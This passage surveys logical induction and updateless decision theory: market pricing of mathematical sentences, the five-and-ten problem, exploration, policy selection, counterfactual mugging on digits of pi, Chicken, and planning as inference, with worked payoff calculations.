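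*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) works out how far from computable such probabilities have to be. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, whether or not PA can prove it, then no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities, because Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The same result follows from the natural-looking assumption that the probability that some number has a property equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

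If one drops this assumption and requires probability 1 only for theorems, the best one can get is a probability computable in the limit. An algorithm can produce estimates that converge on the right value, but one can never tell how close they are, or whether they are too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider this as useless to finite beings as a probability that arithmetic cannot define. Logical induction also converges in the limit, but its estimates must meet a condition along the way.

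### A market in mathematical sentences

Each day, a logical inductor assigns every sentence a price between $0 and $1. One can think of a share in a sentence as paying $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents for φ represents a probability of 10%. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

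The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day n, a trader produces a rule for buying and selling shares, based on the prices so far. The trader must run in polynomial time, which means that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's shares are valued in every "world" consistent with the theorems published so far. A world is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

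For example, suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the proof appears on day 10. The trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10, its shares are worth $1 in every remaining world, so it is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and its gains keep growing without limit. Prices that allow this violate the criterion.

The worlds also matter for sentences that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only on proofs would price provability, and a sentence and its negation could both be worthless. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, these shares are worth at least $10 in every open world.

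Traders must vary their orders continuously as prices change. Without this rule, the market could not work with a sentence χ that means "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents, χ is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worth selling, so a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would trade at every price. A trader that varies its orders continuously must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. The price of χ settles near 50 cents, so the market can handle programs like Q that depend on predictions of their own output.

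### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm satisfying the criterion exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single "supertrader" and, each day, searches the rational numbers by brute force for prices at which the supertrader cannot profit. No method could find such prices in polynomial time, because a trader could then calculate the day's price of χ in advance and place a fixed order to buy or sell. By repeating this each time the result came in, the trader would earn at least 50 cents a round while never risking more than 50 cents.

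One consequence of the criterion concerns theorems that a program can list quickly but that take very long to prove. The price of the nth theorem *on day n* approaches $1 as n grows, however much later the proof appears. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove that it does so on every input. The market's probability on day n for "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1, even though running the program on that input would take much longer.

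The prices of "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" also come to total about $1, even if they don't show which of the three is true. But the price of the general statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on *every* input" stays below $1 even in the limit, because a sentence's limiting price is $1 only if PA can prove it. Checking examples therefore never brings a logical inductor's limiting price for an unprovable generalisation to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method that is coherent in the limit could always reach certainty this way.

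Where the market finds no better pattern, its probabilities approach the long-run frequencies. Suppose the digits of pi in question are at positions that grow so fast with n that nobody can compute the nth one by day n. If no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the probability that the market assigns on day n to the nth digit being a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. If the price of a share that pays $1 for a 7 stayed at 30 cents, a trader that sold shares would make an average of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 cents on each. Nobody has proved that the digits are this unpredictable, so the theorem applies to pi only on that assumption.

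A good record is harder to define. If the market often gives probabilities near 80%, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the fraction may not converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether a single hard-to-compute digit is even. The right probability is 50% for every sentence, but after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, so 50% looks badly wrong.

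The guarantees about what happens by day n still hold only as n grows without limit. The market would still satisfy the criterion if every price were set to zero on day 23, because finitely many bad days do not matter. There is also no general method for calculating how long each price takes to settle. The limiting prices respect every theorem of PA, so by the argument about Q they are not computable, and such a method would make them computable. Someone making a decision on day 1,000 therefore cannot use these theorems to judge whether that day's prices are any good.

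Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It also cannot focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision.

### Using the prices in UDT

Despite these limits, researchers treat the 2016 criterion as a leading proposal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, offers it as one way to go beyond programs that cooperate only when they can prove their opponent will. A logical inductor can assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues. According to the paper, almost none of the possible designs for agents that can read one another's code have been explored.

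An agent that wants to benefit from its influence on the opponent's prediction, however, needs probabilities for the opponent's move conditional on its own output. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the probability that the opponent cooperates is fixed at 70%, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.4. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating for any fixed probability.

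The natural way to use an inductor in UDT is to let its prices supply the probabilities in V(f), the value that a replacement for proof search has to give each policy. On day n the agent then chooses the policy f with the highest value of

E_n(U | A implements f),

which is the expected utility, at that day's prices, conditional on the agent's program A implementing f.

The guarantee that logical induction gives this rule eventually becomes empty for the policies the agent rejects. Conditioning an inductor's prices on a sentence ψ gives an inductor for the same theorems with ψ added as an axiom. But an agent follows only one policy, so "A implements f" is false for every other policy f, and PA can eventually refute it. After that, no world is consistent with both the theorems and the added axiom. *Any* conditional prices then satisfy the criterion, because there is no world in which a trader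 could make unlimited profits.

### A wealthy trader and the $10 bill

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that this gap can lead to bad choices even in the five-and-ten problem. His agent faces the problem afresh each day. On day n it takes the $5 if

E_n(U | A_n = 5) > E_n(U | A_n = 10)

and otherwise takes the $10, where A_n is its choice on day n. To keep utilities between 0 and 1, the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. One would hope that the agent learns to take the $10, but there is a logical inductor with which it settles on the $5.

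In this inductor, a single trader starts with most of the money. It uses its wealth to hold the expected utility of taking the $5 correctly at about 0.5 and that of taking the $10 wrongly at about 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader can do the same the next day because its bets on the $10 are conditional contracts, which are void unless the agent takes the $10.

A conditional contract combines two ordinary trades. Suppose that the price of "U = 1" conditional on "A_n = 10" is c. To bet against it, the trader sells one share of "A_n = 10 and U = 1" and buys c shares of "A_n = 10". By the definition of conditional probability, the money from the sale exactly covers the purchase. The results are

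the agent takes the $5: both kinds of share are worthless, so the trader gains and loses nothing

the agent takes the $10: U = 1, so the trader owes $1 on the share it sold, receives c dollars on those it bought, and loses $(1 − c).

With c near zero, the trader would lose almost $1 per contract if the agent ever took the $10, but the agent never does, so the trader never loses this money. A better-informed trader could bet the other way, but its contracts would be void too, so it would never earn enough to correct the price. As long as the deductive process reveals each day's result before the next decision, the wealthy trader can repeat its bets forever. Demski and Garrabrant call both this failure and the spurious proofs "spurious counterfactuals", because the wrong estimate stops the agent from taking the action that would have corrected it.

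The construction shows only that *some* logical inductors fail in this way. One commenter on the post defended this kind of worst-case reasoning, arguing that an inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse exactly. He expected such problems to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called the question difficult.

Slepnev remarked that agents with a halting oracle solve the five-and-ten problem without special precautions, so the trouble might come from the approximation. The same commenter agreed that this case can be repaired. If the prices respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly each day, and everything already proved has probability 1, then the proof of "if A_n = 10, then U = 1" forces the conditional probability of U = 1 up to 1. The repair does not help when the agent has only inductive evidence about an action's outcome, which is the situation the inductor was needed for.

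Another reader suggested giving money to new traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. That would prevent division by zero, but the wealthy trader would still lose money only if the agent actually took the $10.

### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is epsilon-exploration. Garrabrant chooses a small number ε and changes the rule as follows:

1. If the price of "A_n = 5" is below ε, take the $5.
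2. If the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, compare the two conditional expectations as before.

This is a probabilistic version of playing chicken with the universe. If the price of "A_n = 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take the $10 every day, and traders would profit by buying those shares until the price rose. The agent therefore keeps trying the less attractive bill on days that the inductor cannot predict. Each time the agent tries the $10, the wealthy trader loses money, and eventually it has none left. The agent then takes the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

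Exploration directly worsens an agent's choices. With ε at 1%, an agent that makes ten thousand decisions will take the action it considers worse about a hundred times, and a single disaster among these may outweigh the gains from all the others.

Exploration also shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Garrabrant shows why this is a problem with a variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the $5. The prediction is the price of "A_n = 5" in the agent's own inductor, so the predictor has the same information as the agent and cannot foresee when it will explore. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are as follows.

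| The agent's usual choice | Predicted probability of the $5 | Payoff on taking the $5 | Payoff on taking the $10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |
| $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |

The agent would do far better if it usually took the $5. But exploring on a particular day does not change that day's prediction, so the $10 always looks $5 better, even to an agent that has taken the $5 for years. Such an agent switches to the $10 and ends up with about a tenth of what it could have had.

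If the predictor can foresee the exploration, it predicts each day's choice correctly, so taking the $5 pays $105 and taking the $10 pays $10. The agent then learns the opposite lesson, to take the $5. Occasional exploration lowers its average only slightly, from $105 to $104.05.

Exploration can mislead an agent when its opponent has its own interests and can foresee the exploration. Suppose the agent normally defects in the prisoner's dilemma above, and its opponent can see when it is about to try cooperating. The opponent does best by defecting on those rounds too. The agent then receives 0 each time it cooperates and 1 each time it defects, and concludes that cooperating is worse than defecting.

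Unpredictable exploration leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the opponent tries to imitate the agent but cannot foresee when it will explore, and let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates. The agent's expected payoff is 2q if it cooperates and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q if it defects. An agent that starts out cooperating finds that its rare defections earn 1 more on average, so it learns to defect, and the opponent imitates it. With 1% exploration, the agent's average payoff falls from about 2 to about 1.

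*Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, suggests that the agent should explore policies instead of single actions. *Predictable Exploration* gives the example of "NicerBot", which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. If the opponent cooperates with probability q and NicerBot with probability q + ε, the opponent's expected payoff is

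q × 2(q + ε) + (1 − q) × [1 + 2(q + ε)] = 1 + q + 2ε,

which increases with q. An opponent that sees NicerBot coming should therefore cooperate almost all the time, and the agent learns that being NicerBot pays.

This works only against opponents that assume NicerBot will cooperate if they do. Opponents that choose by an inductor's conditional expectations with ordinary exploration would still defect, for the reason just given. A shrewder opponent might refuse to cooperate until the agent adopts an even more generous policy. The exploration would also have to be predictable to others but not to the agent's own inductor. Otherwise, the estimates for untaken actions would be as unreliable as before.

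### Knowing too much to choose a policy

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the agent can estimate the value of every action correctly. Each day the agent sees a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the predictor does not know. The predictor is otherwise much more powerful than the agent and knows how the agent would respond to either value. The agent keeps the bill it takes. If b = 1, the agent also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 if b were 0.

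Ignoring exploration, the four policies have these values when each bit has probability 1/2:

take the $5 if b = 0 and the $10 if b = 1: 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $110 = $57.50

always take the $5: 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $105 = $55

always take the $10: $10

take the $10 if b = 0 and the $5 if b = 1: 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × $5 = $7.50.

The agent always takes the $10. When b = 0, it can't get the bonus, so taking the $10 is better. When b = 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with b = 0, which its current choice doesn't affect. Exploration doesn't help, because every estimate the agent makes is correct given the bit it knows.

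An agent that did *not* know the bit would learn to take the $5, since that is worth $5 + 1/2 × $100 = $55 to it and the $10 is worth only $10. The agent is therefore dynamically inconsistent, as in counterfactual mugging. (The post says the agent that doesn't know the bit settles on the $10, but this must be a slip, because the post has just explained that exploring into the $5 is rewarded.)

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. People with no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players accept losses on some hands for a similar reason.

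With ordinary probabilities, a UDT agent would go back to its prior and choose the policy worth $57.50. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its first day's prices on the theorems published since, and those early prices may be nonsense. Demski and Garrabrant list combining UDT with logical uncertainty among the main open problems of decision theory. An agent could choose its policy using an inductor that has run only briefly, but the inductor must already have learned enough for the choice to be sensible.

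## How much mathematics an updateless agent should ignore

Omega can play counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi that neither it nor the agent has calculated. The terms are the same as with the coin, with even replacing tails and odd replacing heads. Omega then calculates the digit, tells the agent it is even, and asks for the $100. The agent repeats the calculation and gets the same result.

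Let p be the probability of an even digit according to the beliefs by which the agent chooses its policy. The two policies are worth

pay if asked: (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100

refuse if asked: $0.

Paying is worth $4,950 at p = 1/2, as it was with the coin, and it remains the better policy until p passes about 99%. At p = 1 it is worth −$100. A UDT agent chooses its policy using its prior. A coin can land either way before it is tossed, but the definition of pi makes the digit even, so standard probability theory sets p = 1 before the agent has observed anything. A UDT agent with that prior refuses to pay, while one whose prior treats the digit like a coin pays. The agent that pays is logically updateless, which means that it chooses its policy using probabilities that ignore some mathematical facts it could compute or already knows.

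Better logical counterfactuals would not make an agent pay in the counterfactual mugging. Demski (2017), in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, imagines an agent with a completely trustworthy theory of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The theory would settle the five-and-ten problem, but in the mugging it would correctly imply that paying loses $100, because the digit is even whatever the agent does.

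Demski's agent pays for another reason. It judges strategies by their average results over a sequence of problems, one for each digit of pi. If half the digits are even, always paying earns $4,950 on average. The agent switches strategies only when another on a finite list has a running average more than ε higher. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best on the list, provided that the averages converge and the effects of early mistakes die out. But whether the agent pays depends on the sequence, which acts as a prior that someone has to choose. If the sequence contains only the even digits, always paying loses $100 on average, so the agent refuses, although the current problem is the same.

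### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) replaces the sequence with the agent's own ignorance at an earlier stage of its calculations. When the agent makes its nth decision, it has time to run a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences, up to day n. Let f(n) be a much earlier day. The agent then takes three steps:

1. Run the inductor to day f(n).
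2. Using that day's prices, choose the policy π with the highest value of E_f(n)(U | A implements π).
3. Run the inductor on to day n, give the new prices to π, and take the action that π returns.

A policy here is a program that takes the later prices as input, and these serve as the observation. One such program takes whichever action has the highest expected utility on day n, as an updating agent would. NicerBot is another, since its only input from day n is the probability that its opponent will cooperate. An agent that chooses its policy early can therefore still use what it works out later, because it has committed only to a way of using it.

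The list of policies has to grow so that good ones eventually get onto it, but only slowly. When a long list contains many policies that the agent has evaluated inaccurately, the one that looks best is usually overrated. If this kept happening, traders could profit by betting that all the top-ranked policies would disappoint, and their bets would correct the prices. This works only if the list is short enough for traders to find those policies in time. The agent also tries out policies at moments that its early prices cannot predict, so in the five-and-ten problem it eventually learns to take the $10.

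In the mugging, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n). Suppose the inductor's prices have settled on the first thousand digits of pi by day f(n) and on the first million by day n. The agent then pays if Omega asks about the 900,000th digit, even though by day n the agent can check that this digit is even. If Omega asks about the 500th digit and it is even, the agent refuses. The same method deals with Garrabrant's problem of the agent that knows too much. If the early prices do not yet reflect the bit b, the agent can choose the policy worth $57.50.

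### The agent that can simulate its predictor

Newcomb's problem becomes harder when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. For agents that choose by proof, the usual version gives the predictor stronger axioms to make up for having less computing time. The predictor can then prove what the agent will do, while the agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box. In Demski's version, both use a logical inductor, which the agent can run to day n and the predictor only to an earlier day, m. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box if its probability that the agent will take one box is at least 95%.

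An agent that simply maximises expected utility on day n has already used its extra computing power to simulate the predictor, so it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. In the long run the predictor's market learns to predict any choice the agent settles on, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

Now suppose the agent chooses its policy on day f(n), well before day m. Its prices on that day do not show what the predictor will do, but the predictor has time to follow the choice of policy and will respond to it. By those prices, taking one box is worth about $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. The agent chooses one-boxing and keeps to it on day n, when it can calculate that the box is full.

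With a 95% cutoff it can even take both boxes at random slightly less than 5% of the time, which adds a little under $50 to its average. If the predictor instead puts in a sum proportional to its probability q that the agent will take one box, a policy of doing so with probability q is worth

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,

and the agent does best to take one box every time.

Demski also applies the method to an agent's knowledge that it exists. A creator examines the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant any. If it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it plants them. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or data from its sensors, there may be no moment before the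 agent can make that inference.

### When to choose

Demski calls policy selection a dirty hack, because it works only if f(n) is well chosen and he has no principle for choosing it.

| When the agent chooses its policy | Mugging on a distant, even digit | Predictor weaker than the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Its prices may be nonsense, so it may adopt any policy | It may not see that the predictor responds to its policy |
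| In between | It pays | It takes one box |
| Too late | It already knows the digit and refuses | It already knows what is in the box and takes both |

The logical induction criterion does not constrain how good prices are on any particular day, so the agent cannot use it to tell when the first row ends. There may also be no middle row, because an agent might need more time to understand how the predictor works than to simulate it. If f grows more slowly, the agent will pay on easier digits, but it will also take longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that pays on an easy digit has to take seriously possibilities that a little arithmetic would rule out.

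In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo asked why an earlier stage, on day f(f(n)), should not determine how to use the stage on day f(n). The earlier stage's prices would reflect less mathematics and so be even less reliable, and someone would still have to choose f.

In Troll Bridge, no choice of f seems to help. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring at random. Suppose the agent's axioms prove that crossing causes an explosion. Once the early prices reflect that proof, the agent crosses only when it explores, so the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing causes an explosion would therefore make it true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing causes an explosion. It then stays off the bridge, even if its early beliefs about the bridge were right. A slower f only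 delays this. Demski presents the argument as a sketch and had not checked it in detail.

### What else changes with the digit

Some facts are worth learning before one chooses a policy. Take counterfactual mugging with a coin and a prize of $200, and add a lamp that shows "heads" or "tails" equally often and matches the coin 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the lamp and always pays on tails expects 1/2 × $200 − 1/2 × $100 = $50. An agent that pays only if the lamp shows "heads" expects

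1/2 × (3/4 × $200 − 1/4 × $100) = $62.50.

The agent does better to look at the lamp, as long as the lamp stays the same when Omega imagines the coin landing the other way. If the lamp also changes in the case Omega imagines, the agent should settle on a policy before it looks. A natural rule, then, is to ignore only what Omega would vary and learn everything else.

The rule is hard to apply to pi. If the digit were odd, every correct way of calculating it would have to give a different answer, and so would every calculation that relies on one of those answers. A logical inductor contains every efficient kind of trader, and some may calculate pi by methods nobody would recognise. If Omega changes only the obvious calculations, the others still give the true digit, and the imagined agent responds to them. Omega might then treat two agents differently because one calculates pi in a more roundabout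 way, even though they act alike in every real situation. A problem that treats such agents differently is unfair on the usual definition.

Omega does not need to imagine false mathematics if it makes its prediction while it is still uncertain about the digit. Suppose that nobody can calculate the digit today and that everybody will be able to tomorrow. Today Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even. Tomorrow, if the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000 with probability q, and if it is even, the agent may hand over $100. From today's point of view, an agent that Omega expects to pay is still $4,950 better off on average than one it expects to refuse. The agent therefore still has a reason to ignore a mathematical fact, even if no one can make sense of a world in which the fact is false.

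### Learning what the other player will do

Few agents will ever meet Omega, but Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that bargaining often has the same structure. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver gets 3 for going straight when the other swerves, 1 for swerving when the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. A driver who learns what the other will do and then picks the best response never crashes, but a rival who foresees this will go straight, leaving that driver with 1.

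Suppose instead that a driver commits to going straight and believes there is a 90% chance that the rival will notice and swerve. The commitment is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−10) = 1.7, which is more than 1. If the rival reasons the same way, both commit and both lose 10. Even a rough simulation of the rival may reveal that the rival has committed to going straight, and the best reply is then to swerve. Each driver wants to avoid that position, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much.

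In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action, and the race leaves less time to do it. Versions of one agent can coordinate by returning to their shared prior, but two different agents that discard what they have learned have no reason to expect their priors to match. Players usually arrive at compatible expectations by learning how similar games have gone.

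Demski connects this with the difficulty about mathematics. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, so a rule that forbids updating doesn't naturally allow it. He still thought it wise to ignore observations as UDT requires, but ignoring mathematics no longer seemed to him to make sense. He was uncomfortable with that conclusion because he doubted that observations and mathematics could be cleanly separated.

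Soto generalises the point into a trade-off between using information and keeping the strategic benefits of ignoring it. Knowing the digit of pi is useful to an agent if a quiz host asks for it, but harmful if it makes the agent refuse Omega. The agent cannot avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depended on the facts, a predictor could exploit the dependence as before, and if it did not, the agent would have chosen its policy without them.

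In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that learning new facts cannot hurt updateless agents, because they respond to each one as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that they can learn whatever they like. His trade-off concerns which facts they allow to affect their actions, which they must decide in advance from their priors. In Chicken, the policy "swerve if the rival has committed" prevents crashes but invites bullying, while "go straight regardless" deters bullying but allows crashes. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

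One reader suggested going straight against a bully just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. With the payoffs above, two drivers who let a fair lottery decide who swerves would each expect (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If a driver goes straight against a bully with probability c, the bully expects 3 × (1 − c) − 10 × c = 3 − 13c, which is less than 2 once c exceeds 1/13. Soto welcomed such practical improvements, but replied that a rival with a different idea of fairness might punish that driver in turn.

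Another reader proposed that agents act on all the mathematics they have worked out and ignore only observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still takes one box when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. It refuses Omega when the digit is even, but the reader accepted this loss because such cases seemed rare. Soto answered that rivals might still gain by committing before they had thought, and that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted whether mathematical knowledge can be separated from empirical knowledge. The second point did not persuade the reader, since one can define an agent with a fixed prior over universes that acts on its own internal calculations. The first point is more serious for an agent with such rivals.

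### Mistakes that an agent never corrects

An agent that updates can recover from a poor prior as evidence comes in. Wyeth (March 2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects that a logically updateless agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

Early ignorance alone does not lead to this. In a discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Slepnev imagined two envelopes. One contains $100, the other costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. Under the prior, opening an envelope at random has an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10,000 = −$4,950, leaving both closed is worth $0, and calculating first is worth $100. A UDT agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the right envelope, because its prior implies that the calculation will supply the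 answer, even though the prior does not contain it.

Wyeth's objection applies when the early beliefs are confidently wrong about the value of later calculations. As Demski noted in 2019, an agent will wait until it knows more only if its early beliefs reflect how poor they are. Logical induction does not guarantee that they will.

Wyeth also asks how far back an agent should go for its prior, and the updateless decision theorists he consulted disagreed. The strictest answer is a time before the agent existed, because a creator may have examined its code before running it, as in the example of the flowers. A prior from that time would include no knowledge of the world except, perhaps, what pure reason can establish. If the agent goes back only to its first moments, it is unclear why it should not simply make its commitments then. Wyeth's explanation is that a limited agent cannot think through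 every possible commitment at once, so it has to make them retroactively, as it comes to see their value.

Wyeth prefers to start with an EDT agent that can bind or rewrite itself using everything it knows at the time. The resulting agent is known on LessWrong as "son of EDT". It takes one box in any Newcomb problem it foresaw, and it may have done a lot of mathematics before it binds itself. But it might start rewriting itself in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth accepts that this would bring back many of UDT's problems, and that the agent might end up with a policy that no tidy theory describes.

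### Revising the prior

An agent can also go wrong because a possibility never occurred to it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call the discovery of such a possibility awareness growth. Awareness growth differs from ordinary learning, in which evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis the agent had already considered. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new hypothesis, it works out what its prior should have been if it had thought of the hypothesis from the start, and reconsiders its commitments using that revised prior.

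In an example that Macé and colleagues discuss, Alice realises that the predictor she faces may be "Crazy". The Chicken figures can show what the proposal involves, if a crazy rival is one who goes straight whatever Alice does. Suppose that she has committed to going straight because she assumed that any rival would then swerve. Once she thinks of crazy rivals, she asks what probability she should have given them:

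at 5%, the commitment was worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−10) = 2.35, more than the 1 she would get by giving way, so she keeps it

at 20%, it was worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0.4, so she drops it.

She revises her prior but does not update on the rival in front of her. If the right figure was 5%, she goes straight even when she can see that this rival is crazy, and she crashes.

It may be unclear what prior probability a newly discovered possibility should have had. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew finds that the standard arguments about responding to new evidence, which agree about evidence, support several different norms for responding to awareness growth. Two open-minded agents could therefore discover the same possibility and revise their priors differently.

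Macé and colleagues also allow an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how one ought to set priors. Neither kind of revision applies when the agent calculates a digit of pi, since it had allowed all along that the digit could be odd or even. An open-minded agent can therefore still pay Omega. Soto thinks that the proposal leaves his trade-off in place and only helps to identify commitments that look safe given what we know now. A defender replied that if an agent is aware of specific dangers in its policy, abandoning it can already be the best choice under the revised prior, and that otherwise it would be arbitrary to assume that the policy does more harm than good.

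In his 2024 defence, Demski goes further and calls for a prior that lets an agent learn. He worries that a broad prior will include worlds run by lizards who reward agents for updating. Suppose the prior assigns 1% probability to a world where lizards pay $1,000,000 to any agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. Under that prior, refusing gains an expected 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and gives up 0.99 × $4,950 ≈ $4,900. A UDT agent on Earth therefore refuses Omega, even though it knows the lizards do not exist.

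One critic pointed out that agents that update face a similar problem with a god who promises rewards after death for not eating apples, and that a reasonable prior would give such beings very little weight. Demski accepted the comparison but thought UDT was much worse off, because it faces the lizards as well as the god. Another reader argued that lizards with opposite demands might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected that in many situations a UDT agent with a broad prior would care more about imaginary worlds than about what it knows of its own world.

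His remedy is a condition on the prior. Let P_0 be the agent's prior and P_1, P_2 and so on the probabilities it would have after successive updates. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions agree with what UDT would recommend using P_n. The agent then eventually acts on everything it observes, though perhaps not immediately. It still follows UDT because the condition includes n = 0, so its decisions must eventually agree with what UDT would recommend using P_0.

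Demski introduced the idea with a repeated mugging, in which Omega keeps asking for another $100 based on a single coin toss. He suggested that possible versions of the agent might agree to a bargain that covers one payment but not arbitrarily many. A critic saw no difference between many small muggings and one large one. With a payment every day for fifty years, the agent would lose $1.825 million if the coin landed one way and gain $182.5 million if it landed the other, at the same odds as before. Demski admitted that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

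One reader suggested that if Omega used a digit of pi instead, the agent might stop paying on the day it would have worked out the digit for itself. Demski was not sure that the agent could discover the digit's parity in the relevant sense. An agent that takes seriously the case where the digit is odd should also expect, in that case, to calculate it one day and find that it is odd. In March 2025, Wyeth still hoped that someone would construct a prior under which nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent is competent.

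## Planning as inference in probabilistic models

Planning as inference is a machine learning technique for choosing actions by computing conditional probabilities in a model that contains the agent's actions. Algorithms for doing this already run on ordinary computers. The usual models describe an environment outside the agent, so applying the technique to the agent's own program is a further step. Even in the simpler setting, what a successful agent probably did can differ from what an agent should do.

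### Conditioning on success

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The next state depends, possibly at random, on the current state and the action alone. An agent that knows these probabilities can work forwards from its actions to their likely results. Planning as inference works backwards. One adds a variable to the model that records whether things went well, supposes that they did, and asks which actions probably led there. By Bayes' law,

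P(a | success) = P(success | a) × P(a) / P(success),

where P(a) is the prior probability of the action. Suppose a robot can leave a room by two doors. It has a 90% chance of reaching its charger in time through the left door and a 30% chance through the right. If each door has a prior probability of 1/2, the probability of the left door given success is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes their probabilities given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. This lets planners use any of the many techniques statisticians have for inferring hidden variables.

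A robot that used the left door three times out of four would reach its charger 75% of the time, while one that always went left would get there 90% of the time, so the figure of 0.75 should not be read as advice on how often to go left. The figure also depends on the prior. If the robot seldom uses the left door, so that its prior probability is 0.2, the probability given success is only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 0.43, although the left door is still three times as likely to work. One can find the best action either by comparing the values of P(success | a) or by giving every action the same prior.

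### How success should depend on reward

Some goals are binary, such as a robot reaching its charger, but most rewards come in degrees. The usual solution is to keep a binary success variable and make success more probable when the reward is higher. *An inference perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* traces this use of a binary variable to Cooper in 1988. Different ways of mapping reward to the probability of success can favour different actions.

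Suppose a safe action always yields a reward of 1, while a risky one yields 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The risky action's expected reward is 0.75, so the safe one is better on average. In the table, each action has a prior probability of 1/2, and the success probabilities are scaled so that a reward of 3 guarantees success.

| Success probability | Success given the safe action | Success given the risky action | Risky action given success |
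|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to exp(reward) | exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × exp(−3) ≈ 0.287 | 0.68 |
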